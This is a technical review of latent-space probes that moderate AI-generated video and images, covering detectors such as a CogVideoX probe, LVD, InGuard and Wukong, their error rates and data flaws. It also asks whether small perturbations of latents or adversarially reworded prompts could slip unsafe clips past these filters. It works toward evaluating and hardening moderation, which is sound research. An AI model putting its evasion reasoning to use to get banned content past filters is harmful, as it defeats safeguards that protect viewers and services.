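# Adversarial perturbations of diffusion latents and the robustness of latent-space moderation for generated video

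## How a video diffusion model works and where moderation can look

A video diffusion model is a neural network that generates a clip by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Most current models do this on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that a second network turns into frames at the end. Services that offer these models have to block output that is illegal or breaks their own rules. Since 2024, researchers have built small classifiers, here called latent probes, that use the latent to score the video as violating or not before anyone has watched it. The rules concern what a viewer sees, but the probe scores the latent, so a change too small to alter the video might still change the score.

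Khatri and Prabhu (2026), in *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*, built a latent-space probe for the open video model CogVideoX. They did not test it against deliberate changes to the latent, and they list this among their limitations as an open question for deployed systems. Evidence on whether such changes would fool the probe therefore has to come mostly from related experiments. The answer depends on how the latent is produced, what a classifier does with it, and why small changes can mislead neural networks.

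### One generation in CogVideoX

Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI developed CogVideoX in versions with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024) describe its three-stage pipeline in *CogVideoX*.

In the first stage, encoding, a language model called T5 turns the prompt into a list of vectors. If the user also supplies a reference image, an encoder compresses it into a latent. This encoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns frames into a latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into frames that should match the originals as closely as possible. In CogVideoX, the latent is 8 times smaller than the video in height and width and about 4 times smaller in time, and it holds 16 numbers, called channels, at each position.

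*Frame Guidance* (2025) reports that the encoder turns 49 frames into 13 latent frames. The first frame gets its own latent frame, and the other 48 share the remaining twelve. At 480 × 720 pixels, each latent frame is a grid of 60 × 90 positions with 16 channels. The whole latent therefore has 13 × 60 × 90 × 16, or about 1.12 million, numbers, compared with 50.8 million colour values in the original frames. This 45-fold reduction loses some detail. In the developers' comparison of designs, the chosen design had a reconstruction quality of 28.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 4% of the pixel range. Doubling the channels to 32 raised the quality to 30.5 decibels, while much stronger compression (16 × 16 × 8) made training very difficult even with 128 channels.

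Next, the model denoises a latent that starts as pure noise. It cuts the latent into patches and puts them into one long sequence with the prompt's vectors. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, processes the sequence, which lets every word and every other patch influence each patch. In the image-to-video version, the latent of the reference image is added to the noisy latent as extra channels. Each pass removes part of the noise, and after the last one the decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

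Denoising, the middle stage, takes nearly all the time. Yang and colleagues report that the larger model takes 113 seconds to generate a six-second clip at 480 × 720, using 50 denoising steps on one H800 graphics processor. They measure 2.11 seconds per step, so the 50 steps take about 106 seconds, leaving roughly 7 for everything else, including decoding.

### The clean-latent estimate

A classifier that runs only on the finished latent runs after most of the computation is done. Researchers can run one earlier because each step of a diffusion model provides enough information to estimate the final latent. The formula for that estimate depends on what the network has learned to predict.

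In training, the developers take the latent of a real video and mix noise into it. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that most later work follows:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is an array of the same shape filled with random numbers from a normal distribution, and $z_t$ is the noisy mixture at step $t$. The developers fix the values of $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance. As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1, where the mixture is almost all video, to near 0, where it is almost all noise.

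The network receives $z_t$ and learns to predict the noise in it. Write that prediction as $\hat\epsilon$. Putting it into the formula in place of $\epsilon$ and solving for $z$ gives the clean-latent estimate:

$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The formula subtracts the predicted noise from the latent, then scales up what remains. In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) apply their detector to the result. Obtaining it takes almost no extra computation because DDIM, the widely used sampling rule that carries the latent from one step to the next, already computes it.

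The division causes trouble early on. In the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion, a well-known image model, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is only 0.068 at the noisiest step, according to Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*. An error in the predicted noise then enters the estimate almost 15 times larger. If the schedule begins from pure noise, as they recommend, $\bar\alpha_t$ is zero there and the formula breaks down altogether. CogVideoX uses a schedule of this kind, and so its network predicts a blend of noise and video instead, $v = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$. The estimate becomes

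$$\hat z = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat v$$

with no division in it. At the very first step the input contains no trace of any video, and Lin and colleagues found that their model's prediction there was almost the same whatever noise it started from: an average of everything the prompt might produce. A probe that reads the estimate at that point is in effect checking the prompt a second time.

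Newer models often use flow matching, which replaces the noise schedule with a straight line. Wan2.1, a major open video model, is one of them, as *VoRTeC* (2026) notes. Time now runs the other way, from $t = 0$ for pure noise to $t = 1$ for the finished latent:

$$z_t = t\,z + (1-t)\,\epsilon, \qquad v = z - \epsilon, \qquad \hat z = z_t + (1-t)\,\hat v$$

The network predicts the velocity $v$, the direction and distance from the noise to the video. The clean-latent estimate is the current latent plus the predicted velocity times the remaining time, $1 - t$. For example, if one entry of the latent is 0.5 at $t = 0.4$ and its predicted velocity is 1.2, the estimate for that entry is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.22.

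If the network predicted the velocity perfectly, the estimate would be exact at any step. But many different videos could produce the same noisy latent, and the network learns to predict something close to their average, so early estimates are blurred. They still become useful quickly. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) decoded the estimates of an image model that runs for nine steps. By the third or fourth step the estimates showed a recognisable scene, while the current latent, decoded directly, was still visibly noisy.

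### Three places to check

Moderating the prompt takes the least compute, because a text classifier can block a request before the generator runs. The classifier can also be small, since it can reuse the vectors that the image model's text encoder has already computed. Those built this way by Wang and colleagues add between 6 and 16 million parameters. But a prompt classifier evaluates only the request, and the same request can produce different results on different models. When the same team ran one set of sexually explicit prompts through five image models, an automated annotator flagged 30.5% of the resulting images on one model and 76.9% on another. Users can also reword a prompt so that it passes the filter and still produces the forbidden content, which Pang and colleagues give as a reason to look further inside the model. A text filter also can't check a reference image supplied with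 the prompt.

At the end of the pipeline, an output classifier checks the decoded frames. This is the only check that examines the material the rules apply to, but it runs after the whole clip has been generated, and it adds time of its own. Khatri and Prabhu report that SafeWatch, a video moderation model with 8 billion parameters, takes 3 to 5 seconds per clip, while their probes take 4 to 6 milliseconds. They took the SafeWatch figure from its developers instead of measuring it on their own hardware, and SafeWatch covers many more categories of content, so the thousandfold speed-up they report compares rather different tasks.

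Moderation can also happen between the two, during generation, where the time saved depends heavily on the step at which the probe reads. Khatri and Prabhu place their probe between the last denoising step and the decoder, so a flagged clip is fully denoised but never decoded. For CogVideoX, on the timings above, this saves at most about 7 seconds out of 113. The share saved would be smaller still for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, where decoding takes 2.3% of total time according to *Flash-VAED* (2026).

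That arithmetic changes as denoising gets faster. Developers have cut both the number of denoising steps and the computation in each, but the decoder, which has to rebuild every frame at full resolution, has not sped up as much. *FlashDecoder* (2026) reports that where latent generation runs close to real time, decoding takes more than 64.6% of the total time with Wan2.2's decoder at 720p. *FastFrames* (2026) attributes over half of the delay in a fast video model to a decoder with 73 million parameters, even though the denoising network has 1.3 billion. For models like these, a probe on the finished latent would save most of the time spent generating a blocked clip.

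A probe that reads the clean-latent estimate midway also saves denoising steps. The detector in InGuard stops a flagged image with 50% to 55.6% of the steps still to run. This saving is measured in steps rather than time and applies only to requests that the detector stops; all others run to completion with a little extra computation for the check. Pang and colleagues, working on video, report up to a tenfold saving, although their published algorithm decodes each estimate before scoring it, which adds back some of the decoding work. Checking midway leaves the final result uncertain because the remaining steps can still change the picture.

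### Scores, thresholds and error rates

All these classifiers make their final decision in the same way. The network produces a score $s$, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold $\tau$. If $s > \tau$, the clip counts as violating, and the service can withhold it or send it to a human reviewer. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a clip that scores 0.95 has a wide margin, while a small change in score could reclassify a clip at 0.52.

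Two rates describe the errors at a given threshold. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of violating videos that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable videos that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a figure for one means little without the other. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are violating. Papers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

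Precision also depends on how common violations are. On a test set of 500 violating and 500 acceptable clips, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 475 of the violating clips and 10 of the acceptable ones, for a precision of 98%. If a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 violate, the same classifier catches 950 and wrongly flags 1,980, and its precision drops to 32%. Khatri and Prabhu tested on a set in which about half the clips were violating, so their precision would not carry over to ordinary traffic.

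All of these measures describe how a classifier performs on videos that nobody has altered to evade it.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers have known since 2013 that that kind of performance can collapse under tiny, chosen changes to the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a classifier labelled correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, all of which the network labelled "ostrich" after the change, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the phenomenon with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person,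 only one of which the network recognises. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example, and the change is a perturbation.

One of the 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues is close in design to a latent probe. They trained a simple car detector on the features of a large frozen network, then found faint changes that made the detector miss cars it had recognised before. They changed the pixels, however, not the features that the detector read.

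Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to fool a classifier. On handwritten digits, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. Examples made for one classifier also fooled others, an effect known as transfer, at rates ranging from 2% to 87%.

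*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. A linear classifier multiplies each input entry by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are $n$ entries with weights of equal size, and each entry moves by the same small amount. If the direction of every move matches the sign of its weight, all $n$ contributions add up. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of a single contribution. For the CogVideoX latent in the example above, which has 1.12 million entries, the aligned change would move the score about 1,060 times as far as the random one. Actual probes are not linear, so this calculation does not predict how they would behave, but it does explain why a probe that withstands random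 noise may still be fragile.

An image classifier takes as input the same pixels a person sees, so a tiny change to those pixels barely alters the picture. A latent, however, must pass through the decoder before a person can see the video. To evade moderation, a perturbation to the latent must push the probe's score below the threshold, and the decoded video must still violate the policy. Whether the video still violates the policy can't be determined from the perturbation's size alone, because it depends on how the decoder transforms the change.

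## Classifiers that read the latent: what has been built and measured

At least six research teams have published detectors that work during generation. The CogVideoX probe by Khatri and Prabhu and Latent Variable Defense (LVD) by Pang and colleagues work on video, and the other four work on still images. The six detectors take different inputs, and a change to the latent would reach each of them by a different route, although papers in this field tend to group such detectors as latent-space or in-generation detection.

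### What each detector takes in

Khatri and Prabhu use the finished latent. Their main probe, which has 11.3 million parameters, first runs small three-dimensional filters across the latent's height, width and time, in stages that shrink the grid and widen each position from 16 channels to 256. It then averages over all the positions in each frame, leaving 256 numbers per latent frame, and a six-layer transformer relates the frames to one another. Finally, the probe averages over time, and two small layers turn the resulting 256 numbers into a score. The whole pass takes 5.4 milliseconds on an L40S graphics processor, compared with 4.7 milliseconds for a smaller probe with about 324,000 parameters and no transformer.

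The detector in *InGuard* works earlier, on the clean-latent estimate. It is a ConvNeXt-Base, an image-recognition network with 88.6 million parameters, pretrained on ordinary photographs. *InGuard* replaces the network's first layer so that it accepts a latent, and adds separate outputs for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. Because the network had never processed a latent, training begins with distillation. One frozen copy of the network receives a photograph, a second copy receives the latent of the same photograph, and training pushes the second copy's internal features towards those of the first. The network is then trained to moderate, using clean-latent estimates from actual generations. This order saves time because encoding a photograph takes 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, while generating an image takes 5 to 28 seconds.

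Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, use the predicted noise. Their method, In-Generation Detection (IGD), takes the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50, flattens it into one long list of numbers and passes it through a five-layer network. Solving the formula for the clean-latent estimate for $\hat\epsilon$ shows how the two inputs are related:

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat z}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

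Anyone who has the noisy latent $z_t$ can convert the predicted noise into the model's guess at the picture, $\hat z$, and back, but IGD's classifier receives the predicted noise without $z_t$. The weight of $\hat z$ in the predicted noise is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about 0.07 at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion's schedule and grows as denoising proceeds. Early on, the classifier therefore receives mostly the random noise that the image started from, with a faint trace of the picture.

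LVD classifies decoded frames, although Pang and colleagues describe its detectors as trained on latent variables. The detectors build on VideoMAE, a network for ordinary video, at a resolution of 512 × 512 pixels, which fits the decoding step in the published algorithm. In practice LVD is close to an output classifier that runs early, on blurry drafts. It has a separate detector for each denoising step and counts their verdicts. If $s_i$ is the verdict of the $i$-th detector, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, LVD flags the clip when

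$$\sum_{i=1}^{\eta} s_i \ge \lambda\eta$$

where $\eta$ is the number of steps it checks and $\lambda$ is the share of detectors that must agree. With $\eta = 20$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, twelve of the 20 detectors have to call the clip unsafe. With $\lambda = 1$, all 20 do, so the strictest setting is the one that flags the fewest clips.

*FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also decodes the latent, but with much less computation. It is designed to use one classifier for many image generators, whose latents differ in shape and scale. It replaces each generator's decoder with a linear map, in which every output value is a weighted sum of latent entries plus a constant. These maps have between 12 and 310,000 parameters, and 100 pairs of latents and pictures were enough to fit one that produces a rough but recognisable 128 × 128 image. A low-pass filter then removes fine detail, where noise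 tends to obscure the picture, and an image classifier scores the result. Because FlowGuard decodes the current noisy latent rather than an estimate of the clean one, the filter has to handle noise that such an estimate would already have subtracted.

Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, present Wukong, a detector that collects the denoising network's internal features at step 10, just before the last of the layers that match words in the prompt to regions of the picture. Wukong reuses the frozen weights of that layer to look for seven concepts, among them violence and self-harm, and a small trained network converts the matches into seven scores. They chose an early step partly because of an experiment in which they gave Stable Diffusion one prompt for the first step and an unrelated prompt for all the others. The final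 image still contained elements of the first prompt.

| Detector | Source | Input | When it reads | Material | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX probe | Khatri and Prabhu | Finished latent | After the last step | Video | F1 of 97.3% |
| LVD | Pang and colleagues | Decoded clean-latent estimates | First 20 of 50 steps | Video | Accuracy of 91% to 99% |
| InGuard | *InGuard* | Clean-latent estimate | Just under or at halfway | Images | F1 0.26 to 1.71 points below an image classifier |
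| IGD | Yang and colleagues | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | Images | Accuracy of 91% |
| FlowGuard | Yang and colleagues | Noisy latent after linear decoding and filtering | Step 20 of 50 | Images | F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Wukong | Liu and colleagues | Internal features of the denoising network | Step 10 | Images | F1 of 0.81 to 0.91 |

### Accuracy partway through generation

The test sets differ too much in content and labelling for the last column to be used to rank the detectors. *InGuard* provides the cleanest comparison because it trained the same type of network on finished images and on clean-latent estimates. On five image models, the version that reads the estimate about halfway through denoising scored 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower in F1 than the version that receives the finished image. The gap was smallest on Z-Image-Turbo (92.87% versus 93.13%) and widest on InternVL-U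 (89.61% versus 91.32%).

For still images, then, the halfway estimate contains nearly all the information this kind of classifier uses. False alarms were common in both versions. On Z-Image-Turbo, the disturbance rate, the paper's measure of harm to acceptable requests, was 9.4% for the latent detector and 8.8% for the image classifier. An AI annotator produced the labels and agreed with human checkers on more than 98% of about 1,000 images. The team leaves video, unseen generators, and subjects such as hate and privacy to future work.

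The distillation stage helped most when labelled data was scarce. It raised F1 by 1.6 to 4.3 points with 5,000 training examples, depending on the image model, and by 0.3 to 1.0 points with 50,000 examples. A service moderating a new category with few examples could benefit from the same approach.

A detector's performance drops more when it is moved to an unfamiliar generator than when it reads the latent early. FlowGuard's F1 at step 20 ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 on the five image models that supplied its training data, and from 0.74 to 0.88 on four others. On two of those four, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it missed about a third of the unsafe images. Yang and colleagues report that FlowGuard beats existing methods by over 30% in F1, but they ran those methods on FlowGuard's noisy sketches without retraining them, and one flagged every sketch it received. They also caution that training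 is sensitive to the order in which noisy examples arrive. They add that an AI model labelled the training images while people labelled the test images, so borderline cases may be labelled differently in the two sets.

Wukong gives some idea of how early unsafe content can be detected during generation. Liu and colleagues measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. Wukong's AUC exceeded 0.7 after a single step on all three of their datasets and peaked within the first ten. At step 10, F1 was 0.91 on their own dataset, 0.89 on CoPro and 0.81 on I2P, a collection of prompts that users posted online. Reaching a verdict took about 1.9 seconds, compared with more than 10 for a full generation. Liu and colleagues say Wukong is about as accurate as image filters,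 but their main comparison is with filters that check only the prompt.

IGD's accuracy was 91% at step 5, fell to 81% at step 15 and was back at 90% by step 50. An operator who reads the predicted noise therefore can't assume that waiting longer gives a more accurate result.

The figures for video come from LVD. Pang and colleagues generated 2,112 clips with the model MagicTime, using prompts from the forum 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica. With help from 403 online participants, they identified 937 unsafe clips in overlapping categories. The largest category, "distorted or weird", had 590 clips, so much of this content is unpleasant to watch but not something most services ban. The team then labelled clips from two other models, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter.

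With the first 20 steps and $\lambda = 0.6$, LVD correctly classified 99% of MagicTime clips, 92% of AnimateDiff clips and 91% of VideoCrafter clips. On MagicTime, 20 steps take 34 of the 85 seconds needed for a full generation, a saving of about 60%, so the tenfold saving in time requires stopping earlier. Three steps take 5 seconds on MagicTime, and accuracy after three steps was 90% on MagicTime, 91% on AnimateDiff and 84% on VideoCrafter.

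The team also trained an output classifier of the same VideoMAE type on finished MagicTime clips, but its accuracy was only 77%. LVD's higher accuracy more likely comes from combining predictions across many steps than from a blurry draft holding more information than the finished clip. Using only the first step, LVD was 81% accurate on MagicTime, close to the output classifier, and wrongly flagged 32% of acceptable clips. Requiring agreement across 20 steps cut that to 2%. An output classifier that combined several detectors might improve in the same way, though it would have to wait for the whole clip.

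### What the CogVideoX probe may have learned

The CogVideoX result is the most directly relevant of these to moderating a finished video latent. The larger probe reached 98.63% precision and 95.99% recall, for an F1 of 97.29%, while the smaller probe's F1 was only 83.87%. Khatri and Prabhu conclude that the latent contains rich information about content. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the scores, mainly because of how they assembled the data.

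The dataset has 11,039 ten-second clips cut from 160 longer videos. All the violating clips come from adult websites and all the acceptable ones from YouTube. Videos from the two sources are likely to differ in many other ways, such as lighting, camera work, editing and file compression, and a probe could score well by recognising any of these. The acceptable clips include cooking, sports and news, and the violating clips include both animation and live action, but the dataset has no material that would separate the content from its source.

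Acceptable clips that resemble the violating ones were available. The annotators had noted when the violating content in each adult video started and ended, so the remaining stretches could have served as acceptable clips with the same people, rooms and cameras. YouTube also has plenty of videos that a crude detector might confuse with adult content, such as swimming lessons and wrestling matches. *InGuard*'s image benchmark includes acceptable prompts that come close to a forbidden category, because false alarms are most likely there.

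The test set is also effectively smaller than its 1,103 clips, however the data was split. Khatri and Prabhu say that they assigned all clips from a source video to the same set. The violating videos yielded 56 clips each on average and the acceptable ones 86, so splitting by video would normally miss the target proportions by dozens of clips. Yet each class divides into 80%, 10% and 10% to within two clips, as it would if individual clips had been shuffled. If they were, the probe may have recognised videos it had already seen in training. If the split did follow source videos, the test clips would come from only about 16 of the 160 videos.

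The paper also reports inconsistent class sizes. One table lists 5,086 violating and 5,953 acceptable clips, while the rows of another add up to the reverse. The paper does not give the false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from precision, recall and class sizes. It is about 1.1% if 508 of the test clips were violating, and 1.6% if 595 were. On traffic where one clip in a hundred violates the rules, the probe's precision would be 46% in the first case and 38% in the second.

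It is also unclear which latents the probe learned from. Khatri and Prabhu describe a training procedure in which they ran every clip through both the encoder and the diffusion model. In their limitations, they say that the latents came from real videos passed through the encoder, and that latents from actual generations may differ. Elsewhere they mention probes trained on latents generated from text. The version in the limitations fits the dataset best, since the labels belong to real clips. If it is correct, the 97.29% is the probe's accuracy on real videos, and its accuracy on generated ones has not been measured. Because of this gap, the *InGuard* team used latents of real photographs only for preliminary training.

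Khatri and Prabhu give the size of the full set of latents as 1.2 gigabytes, or about 109 kilobytes per clip. That seems too small, because a single latent frame of 16 × 60 × 90 numbers needs 173 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and ten seconds of video at 24 frames per second would produce about 60 such frames. The figure may be a mistake. They also conclude that their probes are more accurate than a classifier of decoded frames, but they report no accuracy figure for such a classifier. They compare their probes with SafeWatch, their baseline, only on speed and size.

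IGD has a similar weakness in its data. Yang and colleagues took their 1,400 unsafe training prompts from I2P and their 1,400 safe ones from COCO, a set of plain photo captions written by people. Prompts that users write for image generators rarely read like captions, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish the two styles of prompt rather than safe from unsafe content. Each label also appears to depend on the prompt's source dataset rather than the resulting image. When the *InGuard* team ran pornographic prompts from I2P through five newer models, its annotator judged only 3% to 16% of the images to be pornographic. Stable Diffusion 1.5 may well behave differently, but some of IGD's "unsafe" prompts probably produced harmless images. Wukong avoids this labeling problem because Liu and colleagues label each generated image, using several random seeds per prompt.

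A probe that depends on traces of compression or lighting may be less robust as well as less accurate, because someone could change its score by altering those traces without changing the video's subject. The published CogVideoX experiments can't establish whether the probe depends on them. Khatri and Prabhu acknowledge that their violating clips may not represent everything a deployed service would see, and that a yes-or-no label can't separate nudity from explicit activity. They also leave open whether the method would work on flow-matching models such as Wan.

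### When the input changes

If a service lets users supply a reference image, a detector trained on text-to-video latents must also classify image-to-video latents. Khatri and Prabhu report that probes trained on CogVideoX's text-to-video latents lost negligible performance on image-to-video and video-to-video latents, but they publish no figures.

Pang and colleagues do publish figures, and theirs are less reassuring. They fed 200 unsafe images to AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, kept 180 of the resulting videos for each model, and tested them with the detectors they had trained on text-to-video clips. The table gives LVD's true-positive rate over 20 steps for the videos made from images, for ordinary prompts, and for the adversarial prompts in the team's other robustness test.

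| Generator | Input | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 0.6$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | Ordinary prompts | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| AnimateDiff | Adversarial prompts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| AnimateDiff | Reference images | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| VideoCrafter | Ordinary prompts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| VideoCrafter | Adversarial prompts | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| VideoCrafter | Reference images | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

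On AnimateDiff, the true-positive rate for clips made from reference images fell to 0.21 at the strictest setting, so for nearly four in five of these unsafe clips, at least one of the 20 detectors did not flag the clip. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the rate was 0.87, although Pang and colleagues write in their discussion that LVD detects over 95% at that setting. Detection on VideoCrafter was much less affected and was slightly better with reference images at the looser settings.

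Lowering $\lambda$ recovers the missed clips but also causes LVD to flag more acceptable ones. On ordinary AnimateDiff clips, it wrongly flagged none of the acceptable ones at $\lambda = 1$, 12% at 0.6 and 41% at 0.3. The false positive rate for clips made from reference images is unknown, because the team reused its acceptable text-to-video clips for this test. The drop on AnimateDiff came from an ordinary feature of the product rather than an attempt to fool the detector, which suggests that some of the individual detectors had learned patterns specific to text-to-video generation.

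### Tests with adversarial prompts

Three of the teams also tested their detectors on adversarial prompts, which are reworded by an automated search to get past a safety filter. The best-known search method, SneakyPrompt, uses reinforcement learning to find replacements for words the filter would catch. Pang and colleagues used it to produce 117 to 133 unsafe clips per video model. At its best setting, LVD's accuracy was 99% on MagicTime, 97% on AnimateDiff and 96% on VideoCrafter. At the strictest setting, it was 90%, 83% and 77%, respectively.

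IGD was about 94% accurate on prompts from five attack methods, including SneakyPrompt. Wukong's AUC fell from 0.95 on ordinary prompts from its own dataset to between 0.83 and 0.92 on adversarial ones. Liu and colleagues call this a minimal degradation, but that seems to understate the drop to 0.83. Wukong still did far better than the text filters in the same test, the best of which reached 0.65.

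In two of these results, the detector was more accurate under attack than without it. LVD's accuracy on AnimateDiff rose from 92% to 97%, although it caught slightly fewer unsafe clips. The gain came entirely from the acceptable clips, which were evidently easier in the adversarial test. LVD wrongly flagged 12% of them in the ordinary test and none in the adversarial one. IGD's accuracy rose from 91% to 94%, but its ordinary test covered seven categories of unsafe content and its adversarial test covered only sexual content. In both cases the test material changed along with the attack, so the comparison can't isolate the attack's effect.

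Even a flawless version of these tests would provide little evidence about perturbed latents, because an adversarial prompt can evade a text filter and still produce an ordinary latent. Suppose a service banned videos of cats. An adversarial prompt would describe a cat in words that the text filter does not recognise, and the model would then generate an ordinary cat. Its latent would resemble those of other cat videos, so a probe that had learned to detect cats should catch it. Yang and colleagues observed this with IGD. In the text encoder's output, adversarial prompts formed a separate cluster from the ordinary unsafe prompts they derived from, but the predicted noise for the two groups largely overlapped.

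A perturbation of the latent would have to make the probe misclassify a video that still shows a cat. A search for one would use the probe's score as its target, whereas the attacks in these tests were designed for other filters. Pang and colleagues, for instance, do not describe a search that used LVD's output to guide the rewording. Their results do support the claim that a user who only rewords a request to get past a text filter will often still be caught during generation.

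Khatri and Prabhu do not report testing the CogVideoX probe with adversarial prompts, and they say they have "not evaluated the robustness of our probes against adversarial perturbations of the latent space".

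## What counts as a small perturbation of a latent

Anyone who tests a latent probe against perturbations has to limit their size, because a large enough change can turn any latent into any other. Researchers who study image classifiers usually set the limit with a norm, which reduces an array of changes to one number. Norms can be computed for latents too, but the number poorly predicts what a viewer would notice.

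### Norms and budgets

Write the perturbation as $\delta$, an array of the same shape as the latent, with entries $\delta_1$ to $\delta_n$. The two most common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry. One perturbation can be larger than another in the L2 norm but smaller in the L-infinity norm. In a CogVideoX latent of 16 × 13 × 60 × 90, or 1,123,200 numbers, changing one entry by 3 gives a perturbation of size 3 in both norms. Changing every entry by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 10.6, more than three times larger, but an L-infinity norm of 0.01, which is 300 times smaller.

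A budget is the largest norm the tester allows. The most familiar for images is an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. The budget is meaningful because all colour values share one range, and a shift of 8 steps slightly changes the colour or brightness anywhere in the picture. But it is only a rough guide to what people notice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* that perturbations with a low L-infinity norm can look like visible grain, while a change of colour scheme can have a large norm and go unnoticed.

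Latent entries have no common range, and people can't tell what an entry depicts by looking at it. Each channel also has its own mean and spread. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan et al., 2024) reports that the latent channels of the image model SDXL are not centred on zero and have different variances. If one channel has a standard deviation of 2 and another has 0.5, a change of 0.1 is 5% of the first channel's standard deviation and 20% of the second's.

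Normalisation removes this difference. *Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both operations before decoding. A budget in normalised units treats the channels alike, but it still applies to only one model because latents differ between generators.

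A pixel budget does not translate into a latent budget either, because the encoder can amplify small changes. In *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied perturbations that owners add to their pictures to stop diffusion models from imitating them. They limited the change to each pixel and measured how far the encoded latent moved. After normalising both, they found that the latent change could be ten times as large as the pixel change. Ordinary pixel changes may be amplified less, since these perturbations were designed to disturb the model.

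When the same team perturbed latents directly, it allowed a normalised L-infinity budget of 0.5. If the entries of the CogVideoX latent have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, moving every entry by 0.5 would produce a perturbation with half the L2 norm of the latent.

### Distance, appearance and meaning

"Small" could refer to the distance between the latents, the visible difference between the decoded videos, or the change in what the video shows. Moderation policies are about what the video shows, but distance in latent space is by far the easiest to compute.

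In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the same offset at every position of one latent channel and decoded the result. Small offsets changed the image's colours but not its content, while larger ones also altered edges and textures. The team measured the colour change with a standard colour-difference formula and the structural change with a similarity score computed on greyscale copies. As the offset grew, the colour difference rose steadily, while the similarity score stayed close to 1 at first and then dropped. Single channels did not correspond neatly to single colours. Most shifted the image through a mixture of colours, and two different channels could both turn it green.

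Suppose a service bans videos of cats, and adding 0.1 to every entry in one channel of the CogVideoX latent gives a cat video a warmer tint. That channel has 70,200 entries, so the perturbation has a length of 26.5. A viewer would notice the tint but still see the cat. Random noise of the same length, spread over all 16 channels, would change each entry by only about 0.025 and might not be visible.

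A video of a garden might have a cat in one corner, covering 40 × 40 pixels, or less than half a percent of the frame. Replacing the cat with grass changes few pixels, but the video no longer breaks the rule. In the latent, the cat occupies 5 × 5 positions in each of 13 latent frames, or 5,200 entries across the channels. If the values for grass are unrelated to those for the cat, the change has a length of about 102, nearly four times that of the tint. Whether a visible change matters also depends on the policy. A shift from green to red would matter under a rule about ripe tomatoes.

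Some researchers therefore constrain the content and set no limit on latent distance. Chen and colleagues ran a sampler backwards to convert an ordinary picture into a partly noisy latent, then altered that latent until an image classifier mislabelled the finished picture. Uncontrolled changes could destroy most of the picture's original meaning, so they penalised changes to the model's internal record of which parts of the picture resemble one another. They also had to choose the step carefully, because a change made at a noisier step affects more of the remaining denoising and can seriously distort the picture, while one made near the end can alter little.

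### Four outcomes of a perturbation

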